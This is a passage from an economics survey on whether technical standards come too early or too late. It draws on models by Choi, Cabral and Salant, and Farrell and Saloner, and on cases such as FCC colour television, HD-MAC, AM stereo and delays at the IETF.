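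If users could learn both values off-line before the first period, they could agree at once on the better technology without losing any compatibility, and Choi's trade-off would disappear. In practice, simulations cover only part of what matters. Engineers have to check them against real experiments, as Cowan and Foray point out, and users often find uses and faults that the designers did not think of. So cheap testing reduces the value of a trial period in the market without eliminating it. The reduction should be larger when the main doubt is whether a technology works than when it is what people will want from it.

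### When values change

Choi's model assumes that technologies are worth the same in both periods, which is a poor description of most young technologies. He dropped this assumption in a second article from the same year, in the *RAND Journal of Economics* (Choi 1994). In the new model, the values change at random over time and the choice of technology is irreversible. Users learn the current values in each period whether or not anyone has adopted the technology, so they can learn by waiting. He found that early users commit sooner than would be best for everyone. Firms that sponsor a new technology may also choose research that is too safe.

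In *Market Structure and the Timing of Technology Adoption with Network Externalities*, Choi and Thum (1997) reached a similar result for users who adopt a conventional technology when they could wait for a new one. The problem is worse if a single company controls the new technology, because users expect it to charge them for whatever they would gain by waiting.

Both results support the view that people tend to settle too early, and neither relies on the difficulty of switching in the two-period model. However, all three models have network effects and the same economist worked on all of them, so the results are not fully independent confirmation.

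Values can also change in ways that favour early agreement. Cowan and Foray distinguish two kinds of learning. People learn from diversity by comparing many designs, and from standardization by concentrating on one design, which makes its faults easier to spot and fix. Choi's model includes only learning from diversity. If two users working on the same technology improve it by more than 0.50 beyond what they would have achieved separately, the 0.50 advantage of experimenting in the first example disappears. Sharing a standard could also slow improvement, because firms may do less research when rivals benefit from it too. Even so, Cowan and Foray point out that a late standard leaves some users with designs that nobody will support.

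### When the standard-setter changes its mind

Choi assumes in his model that switching to an untried technology is not worth the cost, so nobody wants to reverse an early agreement. *Patent Races, Product Standards, and International Competition* (Jensen and Thursby, 1991) examines standards that a government announces before any product exists and may later regret.

In their model, a home firm and a foreign firm are each trying to invent a product. The foreign firm is ahead in developing A, while the home firm is working on B, a close but inferior substitute. The home government can announce that only B will meet its standard, which will give the home firm a monopoly in the home market. The two products arrive at random times, so nobody knows which will come first.

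The order of arrival matters a great deal. Jensen and Thursby give formulas for a simple market, and one set of numbers that satisfies their conditions produces these annual effects of the standard in the home country:

| Situation | Home firm | Home consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A exists | 0 | −24.5 | −24.5 |
| Both exist | +21 | −19.5 | +1.5 |

The government gains from the standard once both products are on sale. But if A arrives first, consumers have to do without it until the home firm finishes B, and nobody at home benefits in the meantime.

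Suppose the government discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and each firm sticks to its own product. If each product takes between about 15 and 29 months on average to invent, the government gains on balance by announcing the standard at the start, but does better to drop it if A arrives first. If each product takes more than 29 months on average, the government should not announce the standard at the start, but will want to impose one if B arrives first. Jensen and Thursby call such a policy time-inconsistent, meaning that the best decision at one date is no longer the best at a later one.

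Firms can work this out too, so they may not believe the announcement. In the 1950s the US Federal Communications Commission reversed its decision on a colour television standard once a superior system appeared. In September 1988 the commission required high-definition television to be compatible with existing broadcast channels. The Japanese system, MUSE, already had a working prototype, but it did not meet the requirement. The American company Zenith was developing a compatible system that existed only in theory. These two systems correspond to A and B in the model.

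Jensen and Thursby propose a conditional standard, in which the government adopts A if its inventor licenses it to the home firm for a small fixed fee, and otherwise adopts B once B exists. Under their assumptions, this policy is better for the home country than no policy at every date, so the government has no reason to abandon it. Choi's model helps to explain a drawback, which is that the home firm may stop its own research and wait for the licence, and then nobody will ever invent B. The condition protects users against an early mistake but reduces the number of technologies that anyone tries.

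The government in the model wants to help a national company, so the model applies less to a neutral committee, which would have no reason to prefer the inferior product. Such a committee could still choose B because it expected B to be ready first or to be better, and then find that A was on sale and the committee's standard was an obstacle to adopting A. In that case, too, a condition written in advance would be easier to defend than a reversal.

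### Costs that the model leaves out

Choi assumes that an early standard can be set without effort or expense. In practice people have to write it, test it and argue about it. If anyone can use the result free of charge, each user has a reason to leave the work to others. Choi points out that this could bias the outcome against early standardization, the opposite of the bias in his third proposition. The problem is minor with two users, but with several hundred firms it could be larger than the error he identified, and the model gives no way to compare the two.

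He also leaves out converters, which let users of one technology connect with users of another. A cheap converter would recover part of the Δ that users lose during a trial and make experimenting more attractive.

Finally, Choi assumes that the technologies look equally good at the start, so neither user minds which one to try. He also describes a case in which one technology will probably be poor but has a small chance of being excellent. The users as a group should try it, because they can drop it if it fails and all adopt it if it succeeds. But whoever tries it will probably spend the first period with a poor technology, so each user would prefer that somebody else did.

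## Freezing an immature design

A committee standardizes prematurely when it fixes a design even though further trials would be worth more, on average, than the compatibility users gain by agreeing early. Whether the decision is premature depends only on what people knew, or could easily have found out, when the committee made it. In the notation of Choi's trade-off, V_E is greater than V_S but the users agree anyway.

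Because this tests the decision, it can give a different answer from a test of the result. In the earlier example of Choi's two independent technologies, with a quality gap of 10 and a switching cost of 5, agreeing at once is the better plan if compatibility is worth 1 per period. One time in four, the users will then pick the bad technology while the good one goes unused, even though they decided correctly. If compatibility is worth only 0.5, agreeing at once is premature. Three times in four, though, the users will end up with a technology at least as good as the one they passed over, so the result won't reveal the mistake.

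People can misjudge decisions to wait in the same way. Two technologies sometimes prove so similar in a trial that switching isn't worthwhile, and the users have given up compatibility for nothing. Choi warns against calling such a trial a mistake, since nobody could have known that the two would be so similar.

Whether agreeing at once is premature also depends on what users would do after a trial. In the earlier example with three possible outcomes, agreeing at once was better only because the users would not always have converged after a trial. If they could have committed to switching whenever that made the pair better off, agreeing at once would have been premature.

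Some economists use "premature" differently. In *Intervention versus Inter-Platform Competition*, Friesenbichler (2013) uses "excess momentum" to mean the premature adoption of a new technology over a superior existing one. Whether adoption is premature in this sense depends on which technology is better, which people may learn only later. He advises governments to set standards after the initial trial and search phase but before competing technologies exist. This window is narrow, since trial and search usually produce the competitors.

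### The wrong design wins

The light water reactor is the usual example of an early choice that shut out possibly better designs, though no standards body chose it. After the US Navy chose it for submarines, American manufacturers adapted it for power stations. By the time electricity companies were ordering reactors in quantity, engineers had more experience with light water reactors than with most other designs. In Robin Cowan's account, that lead grew because each new light water reactor made the next one a safer purchase.

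Judged by what people knew in the mid-1950s, this looks like premature convergence. There were many very different designs, and nobody knew what any of them would eventually cost. The benefits of compatibility were also modest, since two power stations can feed the same grid whatever reactors they contain. All of this favours trials in Choi's model. But trial reactors are expensive, and engineers find faults faster when they concentrate on one design.

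The case is good evidence that a technology can become dominant before anyone has compared mature versions of the alternatives. It is weaker evidence that the winner was inferior, because the other designs were never developed as much and may have had faults that nobody found. It also can't show that formal standards cause such mistakes, because it didn't involve one.

In 1950 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chose a system from the broadcaster CBS as the official standard for American colour television. The system produced colour by spinning a disc of coloured segments in front of the picture tube (Dishman, 2013, *The Following Program*). Its picture had 405 lines and 144 fields (partial pictures) a second, according to TV Technology's *NTSC Color Celebrates 60th Anniversary*. Existing sets worked at 525 lines and 60 fields, so without alteration they could not show CBS colour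 programmes even in black and white. The rival company RCA was trying to build a compatible system, but its early demonstrations went worse than CBS's.

The commission understood the compatibility problem. Television Digest (1950) printed a proposed rule on 2 September 1950 under which manufacturers would build sets that could also receive the CBS broadcasts in black and white. The same issue included separate opinions by three commissioners, one of whom dissented in part.

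RCA went to court, and while the case delayed CBS, manufacturers sold many more black-and-white sets that were incompatible with the CBS system. CBS began making colour sets in September 1951, at $500 each. According to TVWeek, the government banned their production a month later to save materials for the Korean War, and by then CBS had sold no more than 100. On 17 December 1953 the FCC approved a compatible system instead. In the decision, printed in Broadcasting Telecasting (1953), the commission reasoned that compatibility left people freer to choose whether to buy a colour set, since they could receive the programmes in monochrome without one. It also noted that thirteen manufacturers had demonstrated receivers.

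The 1950 standard was arguably premature. The commission knew that RCA was working on a feature that the CBS system lacked, and that the number of incompatible sets was growing. But the case doesn't show what the market would have done with CBS colour, because the lawsuit and the ban came before many people could buy it. They also limited the damage from reversing the standard, which made only about 100 owners' sets obsolete.

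The replacement complicates the lesson, because the FCC also approved it before the public owned colour sets. According to *U.S. Color Television Fundamentals*, the 1953 standard was still providing good service in 1977. By 1992 its limits were well known. *Standard Setting in High-Definition Television* (Shapiro and Farrell, 1992) lists flickering, ghosting and a low resolution that became more obvious as screens grew. Some came from black-and-white television, with which the colour system had to be compatible. So the commission corrected its 1950 mistake partly by accepting the constraints of black-and-white television for another forty years.

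### Rivals stop improving their designs

A committee can choose a good design and still do harm if agreement removes the reason to improve it. Cabral and Salant (2009), in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*, built a model of this problem, with the third generation of mobile telephony in mind. Two firms each own a technology at level 0, the current generation, and either can reach level 1, the next generation, through research. In each period:

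1. The firms decide whether to adopt a common standard. Once they agree, they keep it for good.
2. Each firm chooses its chance of success in research. A chance of ρ costs ½ρ², so every extra bit of certainty costs more than the last.
3. The firms collect their profits for the period.

Under a common standard, both firms immediately get any improvement that either one makes, whereas under separate standards a firm that reaches level 1 alone can keep the improvement to itself until the other catches up or the two agree to share it.

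Cabral and Salant deliberately chose their other assumptions to favour standardization. The firms' combined profits are always higher with a common standard, bargaining costs nothing, and the firms split the gains from any agreement equally. Firms that cared only about the current period would always standardize.

Free riding changes this. Suppose having the new technology next period is worth 1 to each firm in today's money. Under a common standard, a firm's success matters only if the other firm fails, since otherwise it would get the new technology anyway. If the other firm succeeds with probability ρ, the marginal benefit of effort is 1 − ρ. The marginal cost is ρ if both firms choose the same effort, so each chooses ρ = 1 − ρ, or one half.

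Now suppose that the firms wait one period before agreeing. If only one succeeds, they will standardize on its technology immediately afterwards, but the leader can negotiate better terms because it would do better than the laggard if the talks failed. Let the leader gain an extra 0.2 and the laggard lose 0.2. Success is then worth 1.2 if the other firm fails, and 0.2 if the other firm also succeeds, because succeeding keeps a firm from being the laggard. Each firm chooses ρ = 1.2(1 − ρ) + 0.2ρ, so ρ = 0.6.

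| Per firm, unless stated | Standardize now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in research | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chance that at least one firm succeeds | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Research cost | 0.125 | 0.18 |
| Expected cost of still having the old technology | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Both costs together | 0.375 | 0.34 |

Waiting saves each firm 0.035, so the firms do better to wait if a common standard on the old technology would earn each of them less than that in a period. They then standardize as soon as one of them succeeds, and the old generation never has a common standard.

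The result holds if the immediate benefit of compatibility is small, as in the example, and the difference in profit between a leader and a laggard is also small. Cabral and Salant don't claim that these conditions are necessary. If the leader's bargaining bonus were more than two thirds instead of 0.2, the firms would race so hard that the extra research would cost more than it was worth to them.

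Cabral and Salant assume that customers can call each other whichever technology they use, so separate standards affect them mainly by raising prices. If separate standards add little to the cost of serving each customer, waiting is best for society whenever the firms choose it. If consumers lose a lot from incompatibility, a mandatory standard may be better.

The firms in this model foresee the free riding and refuse to agree too early, so the harm comes from a regulator who forces them to. Choi's users, by contrast, agree too early voluntarily because they fear that they won't converge later. The models differ largely because Choi rules out payments between users, while Cabral and Salant let the firms reach any agreement that benefits both. Cabral and Salant accept that the firms may prefer to standardize early if agreement is much harder once one firm is ahead.

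Cabral and Salant's strongest assumption is that firms share all their improvements under a common standard and none under separate standards. In practice, a firm that follows a common standard can still patent its inventions and sell a better product than its competitors, and firms with separate standards often copy each other. Cabral and Salant say that reality lies somewhere between the extremes, and they expect their conclusion to hold as long as a common standard increases free riding. That seems right, but the size of the effect is then an empirical question. It should be largest where the standard covers the part of the technology that firms are trying to improve.

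### Details that nobody has tested

The ISO framework for information resource dictionaries, which Byrne and Golder studied, was part of a wider effort to standardize the software that keeps track of an organisation's data. An American committee published a standard for such systems in October 1988, and ISO published its framework in June 1990. Both groups then specified how other programs should connect to a dictionary, but the American specification, published in February 1992, was incompatible with the ISO one, published that May.

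In September 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *A Compatibility Analysis of the ANSI and ISO IRDS Services Interfaces* (Berube 1992). No product could comply fully with both standards. The two committees had started from the same concepts, but the American committee wanted people to be able to move between products without relearning them, while the ISO committee wanted software tools to be able to move. These aims influenced the details. The ISO standard controlled access to data column by column, and the American one only table by table. The standards also recorded successive versions of the same data in incompatible ways, and Berube thought that "neither is likely to be the final solution".

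The ISO framework had the opposite fault. Berube argued that it won general acceptance for the same reasons that it had, in a sense, failed. It was imprecise and left out critical matters such as version control and access control. Keeping an early standard small, as is usually advised, reduces the risk of getting untried details wrong, but leaving out everything contentious may produce a document that engineers can't build from.

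Berube wrote before anyone knew how the standards would fare, so the report is better evidence that they were premature than a judgment made in hindsight would be. Berube concluded that discussion would remain academic until people had implemented and used enough of these products, because neither the concepts nor the implementations were mature. Berube suggested revising the framework as implementations appeared rather than stopping work. Berube also acknowledged that while a buyer who invests too early may lose part of the money, one who waits postpones the benefits.

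### Standards that nobody adopts

The dictionary standard then failed to spread. Byrne (2001), in *A longitudinal study of the diffusion of the ISO/IEC information resource dictionary*, followed it for eleven years and concluded that newer technologies had overtaken it. These included middleware, software that passes data between programs, which reduced the need for a central dictionary. Byrne also blamed the lack of an installed base and the slow pace of consensus. The framework is still formally in force, and ISO confirmed it as recently as June 2022, so a listing in ISO's catalogue is poor evidence that a standard is used.

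Byrne's study covers one case with several causes, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to early timing. If organisations no longer wanted central dictionaries, even a perfectly designed standard would have failed. The complaint about slow consensus is that standards arrive late, which can happen to anticipatory standards too, because a committee can start before a technology exists and finish after the market has moved on. The harm was also limited, because a standard that nobody uses can't lock anyone in, though suppliers had to deal with a confusing set of rival specifications and the committees lost years of work.

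The European Community's plan for analogue high-definition television failed despite having legal backing. A 1986 directive required satellites built for direct broadcasting to use MAC, a family of analogue formats. A high-definition version, HD-MAC, was to follow. The satellite broadcaster Sky avoided the requirement by using satellites that the directive did not cover, and transmitted in the older PAL format, which worked with the sets viewers already owned. In 1990 the American company General Instrument proposed a fully digital system, and other American developers soon turned to digital designs. A second European directive, in May 1992, still required HD-MAC for high-definition satellite broadcasts that were not fully digital. The Community abandoned the plan in 1993.

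This case is good evidence that legal backing doesn't guarantee adoption when broadcasters can get around the law and viewers have no reason to buy new sets. It is weaker evidence that the 1986 choice was premature. Few engineers then expected anyone to fit a digital high-definition signal into an ordinary broadcast channel, so waiting for one would have seemed unwise. By 1992 the digital designs were public, so the decision to persist is much harder to defend. The exception for fully digital broadcasts suggests that lawmakers had some idea digital broadcasting was coming.

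### What surveys of firms add

Four cases can't show how often early standards do harm. *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017) looks for broader patterns in the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, which covers firms across Europe. The paper examines how formal standards and regulation affect innovation efficiency, roughly what firms get for the resources they put into innovation, at different levels of market uncertainty.

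| | Low market uncertainty | High market uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standards | Lower efficiency | Higher efficiency |
| Regulation | Higher efficiency | Lower efficiency |

The top row is only limited evidence against worrying about premature standards. Young technologies usually face uncertain markets, but so do some mature ones. A clothing company may have no idea what will sell next year, even though everyone knows how to make a shirt. The survey also can't measure the effects of a standard that nobody adopted, such as the dictionary framework.

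The bottom row better fits two of the cases, in which the FCC and the European Community each used the law to choose a television system in an uncertain market. Blind and colleagues base their explanation partly on information asymmetry, the gap between what regulators and firms know. That gap should be widest when a technology is new, and it should affect a committee of industry engineers less.

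Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam (2025) report the same finding in the body of *Standards and Innovation*, an evidence review for the British innovation agency, but their summary states the reverse, that standards restrict efficiency in volatile markets. They also cite evidence that firms treat work on standards as a substitute for patenting and publishing. This would be consistent with weaker research incentives under a common standard, but a firm with a fixed number of engineers might make the same trade simply because their time is limited.

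None of this evidence directly measures the effect of timing. According to *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation*, people have long noted the harm of standardizing too early or too late, but nobody had systematically studied how the timing of standards affects innovation. The British survey's finding that rather new standards constrain firms is closer to a measure of timing, but it partly depended on the choice of statistical model. Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam add that most research covers mature sectors. They also cite work suggesting that some standards restrict experiments at first and help later. If so, a study's result would depend on how many years after the standard the researcher measured its effects.

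### Alternatives that nobody built

A larger problem for both the cases and the surveys is that nobody finds out what a rejected technology would have been worth. Choi concludes that an early standard is immune to criticism when people can judge a technology only by using it.

Any list of premature standards probably leaves out those that stopped all work on a better design, because there would be no alternative to compare them with. People can fault the FCC's 1950 decision because RCA kept working on compatible colour, and HD-MAC because American firms built digital television. In both cases someone outside the standard-setter's control developed the alternative, which also limited the damage. The light water reactor comes closest to having stopped all such work, so it is hard to settle whether it was inferior.

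The surveys can compare firms that are more affected by standards with firms that are less affected, but they also miss products that were never invented because of a standard.

Records from the time of the decision can help show whether a standard was premature, because the definition of prematurity depends only on what people knew then. A researcher can check whether the committee knew of untested alternatives, how different they were, and what a trial would have cost. The separate opinions in the FCC's 1950 report and Berube's comparison are evidence of this kind. Claims that a standard was premature need some scrutiny, since they often come from people whose design lost. RCA, for example, would have objected to the 1950 decision whether or not waiting was worthwhile.

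## Arriving after practice has settled

A committee that avoids standardizing a design before it is mature can instead wait too long. Its standard is late if users are already too committed to existing designs to switch to a better common one, or if the committee can only ratify what the dominant firms already do.

The earlier office example shows how switching costs limit what a late standard can do. If the users of program A all moved to program B together, each would gain about 2 after paying a switching cost of 2. A committee could still help them by choosing B and setting a date for the move. If the switching cost were 5, the same move would leave each user slightly worse off, so the committee would be too late even though B would still be the better program.

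A standard that arrives slowly isn't necessarily too late. American railway builders were using at least 23 gauges in the 1860s, as Simcoe and Watson (2016) recount in *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering*. Where two gauges met, workers had to move the freight from one train to another, which often took a day or more. In the summer of 1886, the southern railways converted more than 13,000 miles of track to a gauge that worked with most of the northern network. The delay was expensive, but the railways could still switch, partly because there were few enough companies to agree on a date.

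Ratifying existing practice is often harmless too. When ISO published PDF as a standard, people went on using the format, and nobody had a clearly better one for ISO to choose. Ratification does harm when the standard was meant to change what firms do. If the largest bolt makers sell bolts that are too weak, a standard copied from their catalogues will make those bolts look safe without making them stronger. The same could happen if a committee copied the safety frameworks AI companies have written for themselves.

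### Waiting for someone else to move

The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner explained in three articles why users get stuck on an old standard. The first, *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), models firms that decide in turn whether to leave an old standard for a new one. If every firm knows that all of them would gain, they all move. The last firm will move if the others have, so the one before it can safely move too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first.

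Firms can miss out on a shared gain when they don't know what the others want. Suppose two firms would each gain 3 if both moved, while a firm that moved alone would lose 4. Each wants to move but thinks there is only an even chance that the other does too. Going first is then worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 4 = −0.5, so both stay where they are and miss a gain of 3 each. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. A firm would go first only if it were more than 57 per cent sure that the other wanted to move.

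A meeting solves this problem, because two keen firms have every reason to say they are keen. But Farrell and Saloner found that talking can make things worse when the firms disagree. A reluctant firm might follow a keen one that has already moved, but if it announces its reluctance beforehand, the keen firm may never move.

Users can also get stuck when they know each other's preferences perfectly but choose at the same time. In an example from Simcoe and Watson, three players each have a different favourite among three standards. Each player receives $2 for every player on its chosen standard, including itself, plus $3 if that standard is its favourite. If each picks its favourite, each receives $5, and moving alone to another player's favourite would pay only $4. All three would be better off on the same standard, where two would receive $6 and the third $9. One player could bring this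 about by publicly committing to its favourite, since the others would then do best to follow.

### Newcomers who leave others behind

In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Farrell and Saloner model new users arriving over time while existing users keep the technology they have. Inertia is still possible because the first people to adopt a new technology would bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible. They may therefore choose the old one, even though everyone who came after them would have gained from a change.

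The opposite can happen as well. Say ten people own technology A, which is worth 5 on its own, and six newcomers arrive together. B is worth 17 on its own, and every user gains 1 for each other person on the same technology. A newcomer would get 5 + 15 = 20 from A and 17 + 5 = 22 from B. The newcomers therefore choose B and gain 12 between them. The ten owners of A each miss out on 6, or 60 in all. Farrell and Saloner call this excess momentum. (Simcoe and Watson use the same phrase for an old technology that keeps its lead because users put off choosing a new one.)

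So a committee can't assume that users will hold off on choosing a technology until it sets a standard. By then, users may be stuck on a technology that most of them would like to leave, or newcomers may already have made a change whose harm to existing users outweighs its benefits.

### Committees as waiting contests

Firms on a standards committee usually have their own designs. Each would rather have a common standard than none, but each wants its own design to be the standard, so each has a reason to hold out longer than the others. In *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988), Farrell and Saloner compared this kind of committee with a market in which firms launch products without first agreeing on a standard, and with a mix of the two.

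To simplify the comparison, suppose two firms have two years to settle on a standard. A firm gets a payoff of 4 if its own design wins, 2 if the rival's wins, and 0 if the firms end up with incompatible designs.

- In the committee, the firms meet once a year, and each either insists on its design or gives way. If one insists and the other gives way, they have a standard. Otherwise they try again at the next meeting, if there is one.
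- In the market, each firm decides once a year whether to launch its product or wait. If one launches, the other follows. If both launch at once, they are incompatible for good.
- In the mix, the firms hold a meeting each year and, if it fails, can launch before the next one.

Neither firm can predict the other, so each acts at random, with odds that leave the other no better off insisting than giving way. At the last meeting, that means giving way one time in three, because 4 × ⅓ = 2 × ⅔. The chance that exactly one firm gives way is then 4 in 9. Working backwards from the last chance to the first gives these results:

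| How the firms decide | Chance of a common standard | Average payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Market only | 57% | 1.71 |
| Committee only | 62% | 1.87 |
| Committee, with freedom to launch | 67% | 2.00 |

The committee does better than the market because its failures are reversible. If both firms insist on their own standards at the first meeting, they can meet again, but if both launch, they can't undo it. Combining the two does better still, because meetings settle some disputes before anyone launches and a launch can settle some of the rest.

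Farrell and Saloner's own model also ranks the committee above the market. The committee is slower but produces a common standard more often, and it remains the better choice even after counting the losses from delay. The result depends on the assumption that the second firm follows as soon as the first has launched, but firms that have already spent heavily on their own design may not follow.

Extra meetings would hardly help in this example. However many the firms hold, neither can expect a payoff above 2, which it would get by accepting the rival's design on the first day. Choosing the design by coin toss would give each firm an expected payoff of 3.

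The coin toss seems less attractive if one design is better and only its owner knows it. A firm with a good design will hold out longer, so delay helps to pick the better one. Farrell and Simcoe found in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* that either method can be better, depending on whether the gain in quality is worth the wait. Letting a neutral party break deadlocks can work better than either, even if that party knows nothing about the designs.

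Another remedy is competition between committees. Van Wegberg (2003), in *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions*, argues that smaller rival groups tend to decide faster than one committee for the whole industry, at the risk of choosing incompatible standards. A single committee doesn't necessarily avoid that risk, because its members can start selling their own designs during the talks to strengthen their position. Van Wegberg advises such a committee to reach agreement before they start. A committee can save time by leaving the details of a standard open, but products built to it may then be only partly compatible.

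### A slow standard against a ready one

Users may already have a de facto standard while a committee is still working on a formal one. *Coordination on Formal vs. de facto Standards* models two players who choose between a mature de facto standard and a formal one that is still improving. The formal standard is better and more legitimate, but it takes longer to develop. The outcome depends on how the players coordinate, how much they value compatibility, and how good the formal standard eventually becomes.

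It is easy to underestimate how much is lost by waiting for a formal standard. Suppose a de facto standard is worth 5 a year and a formal one 7 a year, and the industry will replace both after ten years. The de facto standard is worth 50 in total. The formal one is worth 56 if the committee finishes in two years, but 49 if it takes three. Users who expect the longer delay will buy equipment for the de facto standard now, and will then face switching costs when the committee finishes. An expected delay can therefore make a standard too late, even if the committee would have finished in time had everyone waited.

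### Narrow windows, blind giants and angry orphans

Paul David described the dilemmas of public agencies in such markets in a 1986 paper called *Narrow Windows, Blind Giants and Angry Orphans*.

The narrow window is the short period in which a modest intervention can change which technology wins. Network effects magnify small early leads, so the window can close within a few years of the first sales, and nobody can be sure beforehand when that will happen.

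The agency is a "blind giant" because it has the most influence over the outcome at the beginning, when it knows least about the competing technologies.

The angry orphans are people who bought a technology that lost. Their equipment still works, but suppliers stop making parts, software or programmes for it. They have good reason to oppose any standard that excludes their technology, which makes a late decision harder than an early one.

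David suggested that an agency that can't yet tell which technology is best should try to keep the choice open, for instance by helping whichever one is falling behind. This would give everyone more time to learn, but it would also leave more orphans, users stuck with the losing technology, if the weaker one loses anyway. Converters between rival systems would help them. Agencies may also have less power than they once did. David and Steinmueller (1996) observed in *Standards, trade and competition in the emerging Global Information Infrastructure environment* that in telecommunications, de facto standards and voluntary agreements were replacing the engineering decisions of public network operators.

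American AM stereo radio ran into all three problems. By the late 1970s several companies had developed AM stereo systems, and more Americans were listening to FM, which had offered stereo since 1961. In 1980 the FCC announced that it would choose Magnavox's system. Critics attacked the commission's evaluation of the rival designs, and in March 1982 it decided to let stations use any of five systems and leave the choice of a standard to the market.

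An AM stereo receiver built for one system might not decode another in stereo, so stations had little reason to invest until listeners had the right sets, and listeners had little reason to buy sets until they knew which system stations would use. The contest narrowed to Motorola's system and one from the inventor Leonard Kahn. In 1992 Congress ordered the FCC to set a standard, and in 1993 the FCC chose Motorola's, which most AM stereo stations were already using. By then music listeners had largely moved to FM, and stations that had installed Kahn's equipment were left with a system that wasn't the standard.

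The 1993 AM stereo standard was late in both senses. It ratified the market leader's position, and it came too late to help AM stations compete with FM while they still had a music audience. The FCC had made the opposite mistake with colour television in 1950, when it chose a system too early. In 1982 it avoided choosing an AM stereo system too early, but by not choosing one at all it missed the period when a standard could have helped AM stations.

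A standard in 1982 might not have saved AM stereo. FM sounded better in other ways and was already ahead. Australia made Motorola's system its single standard in the mid-1980s, and AM stereo eventually faded there too. The FCC probably denied the technology its best chance by refusing to set a standard, though that chance may have been small.

### How long committees take

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, provides evidence that conflict slows committees down. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) uses the IETF's public records of every draft to explain why the organisation slowed down between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial.

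In the 2010 manuscript of the article, Simcoe analysed 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups. Proposed standards took an average of 774 days from first draft to final revision. The average was 490 days for those first submitted in 1993 and 1,002 days for those first submitted in 2001. Over roughly the same years, the share of participants from the private sector rose from about 50 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

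The two trends could have coincided by chance, or because protocols were becoming more complicated, so Simcoe compared standards with IETF documents that aren't standards, such as experimental proposals and implementation advice. These go through the same process, often in the same working groups, but firms have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. Simcoe measured commercial interest in each working group by the share of commercial addresses among the organisations on its email list, which he calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He then checked whether a higher share delayed standards more than it delayed the other documents.

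In the main estimate, each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the other documents. The average share rose by 30 points, which implies nearly eight months of extra deliberation. Comparing documents only within the same working group gives 5.4 days per point, or more than five months in total. A method that allows for authors turning a contested standard into an advisory document gives 12.3 days per point, or about a year in total.

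The effect was largest for applications and the protocols just beneath them, where companies were inventing new products. It was close to zero for routing, near the bottom of the system, where the basic design had already settled. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer, possibly because those authors had fewer concessions to trade. Companies can bargain across several standards, while a university researcher may be working on only one.

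Conflict doesn't explain the whole slowdown. The documents that weren't standards also took about 31 days longer each year, compared with 49 days for standards. Much of the increase probably came from something that affected both, such as congestion in the review process.

Some delay can also be worthwhile, because in Simcoe's model designs improve while the committee argues. Delay becomes excessive when members gain privately from winning and can't easily compensate the losers. Earlier drafts of the article found that other documents cited the slower standards more often, which might mean that delay improved them or only that people argue longer about important standards. Simcoe also points out that the IETF handled a very difficult transition fairly well, given how quickly the internet was growing.

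### Proposals that authors give up on

These averages leave out standards that nobody finished. Ganglmair and colleagues followed 16,091 IETF proposals begun between 1996 and 2009, and only 24 per cent reached publication. Almost 40 per cent never got past the first version. Authors who kept revising became less likely to give up, and by the fifth version the chance that they would do so at any given point was below 10 per cent.

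An author who gives up may have recognised a bad idea or lost patience with a good one. To separate the two, Ganglmair and colleagues built a model in which every proposal is either publishable or not, and the authors don't know which. Publishable here means able to win consensus. Each revision costs effort and gives a publishable idea a fixed chance of a breakthrough, after which the authors know that it will succeed. Without a breakthrough they grow more pessimistic. If *p* is the share of proposals that are publishable and *b* is the chance of a breakthrough per revision, then after *t* unsuccessful revisions the probability that the idea is publishable is:

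p(1 − b)^t / [(1 − p) + p(1 − b)^t]

Ganglmair and colleagues estimated *p* at 0.59 and *b* at 0.17 (0.172 in the online appendix to the 2025 version). With these figures, an author is at first 59 per cent sure that an idea is publishable, but only 36 per cent sure after five failed revisions, so more than a third of the ideas that authors abandon at that point would be publishable. Over the whole process, the model implies that authors abandon about two thirds of the publishable ideas.

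That fraction depends on the model, since nobody can observe whether an abandoned proposal would have succeeded. Among the versions of the model estimated on all proposals meant as standards, the lowest publishable share is 42 per cent. Only 15 per cent of those proposals succeeded, so even on that estimate authors dropped more than 60 per cent of the publishable ones. Giving up can be sensible for authors, who have other uses for their time and usually get only a modest reward for publication, but the people who would have used the standard lose out.

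Authors learned faster when they were more experienced and when other members discussed their proposal more by email. Of the proposals that began inside a working group, 56 per cent were published, compared with about 14 per cent of the rest. Some of that gap must exist because the working-group proposals were better, but it suggests that a committee could lose fewer good standards by giving early drafts more attention.

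### How often lock-in does harm

The worry about setting standards too late assumes that markets get stuck with worse technologies, but the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that this happens often. Lewin's (2001) largely sympathetic review, *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, reports their claim that nobody has satisfactorily documented a plausible case of harmful lock-in. They also re-examined VHS against Betamax and Windows against the Macintosh, and found the evidence for harmful lock-in inadequate in both cases.

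Keyboard layouts should be easy to compare, because buyers care mainly about speed and accuracy, and an experiment can measure both. The best-known evidence for the Dvorak layout is a 1944 US Navy study. Liebowitz and Margolis found flaws in its method and signs that August Dvorak, who owned the patent, had helped to run it. A more careful government experiment by Earle Strong in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak. Later ergonomic studies found no clear advantage for the layout either.

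In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) objected mainly to where his critics put the burden of proof. They treated the market's outcome as close to the best one until somebody showed otherwise. David argued that to justify this, they would have to work out what the best outcome was and show that the actual one came near it, which they had not done. He also rejected as circular their argument that somebody would already have profited from a better keyboard. The most profitable choice for one firm, given what everyone else uses, can differ from the best choice for all firms together, as with the office that stays with program A.

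David requires less of a historical case than his critics do. To show that history mattered, he needs only a point at which several stable paths were open and people acting for other reasons settled on one without intending to. Showing that the market failed also requires evidence that the same network effects kept prices from guiding people to the better path.

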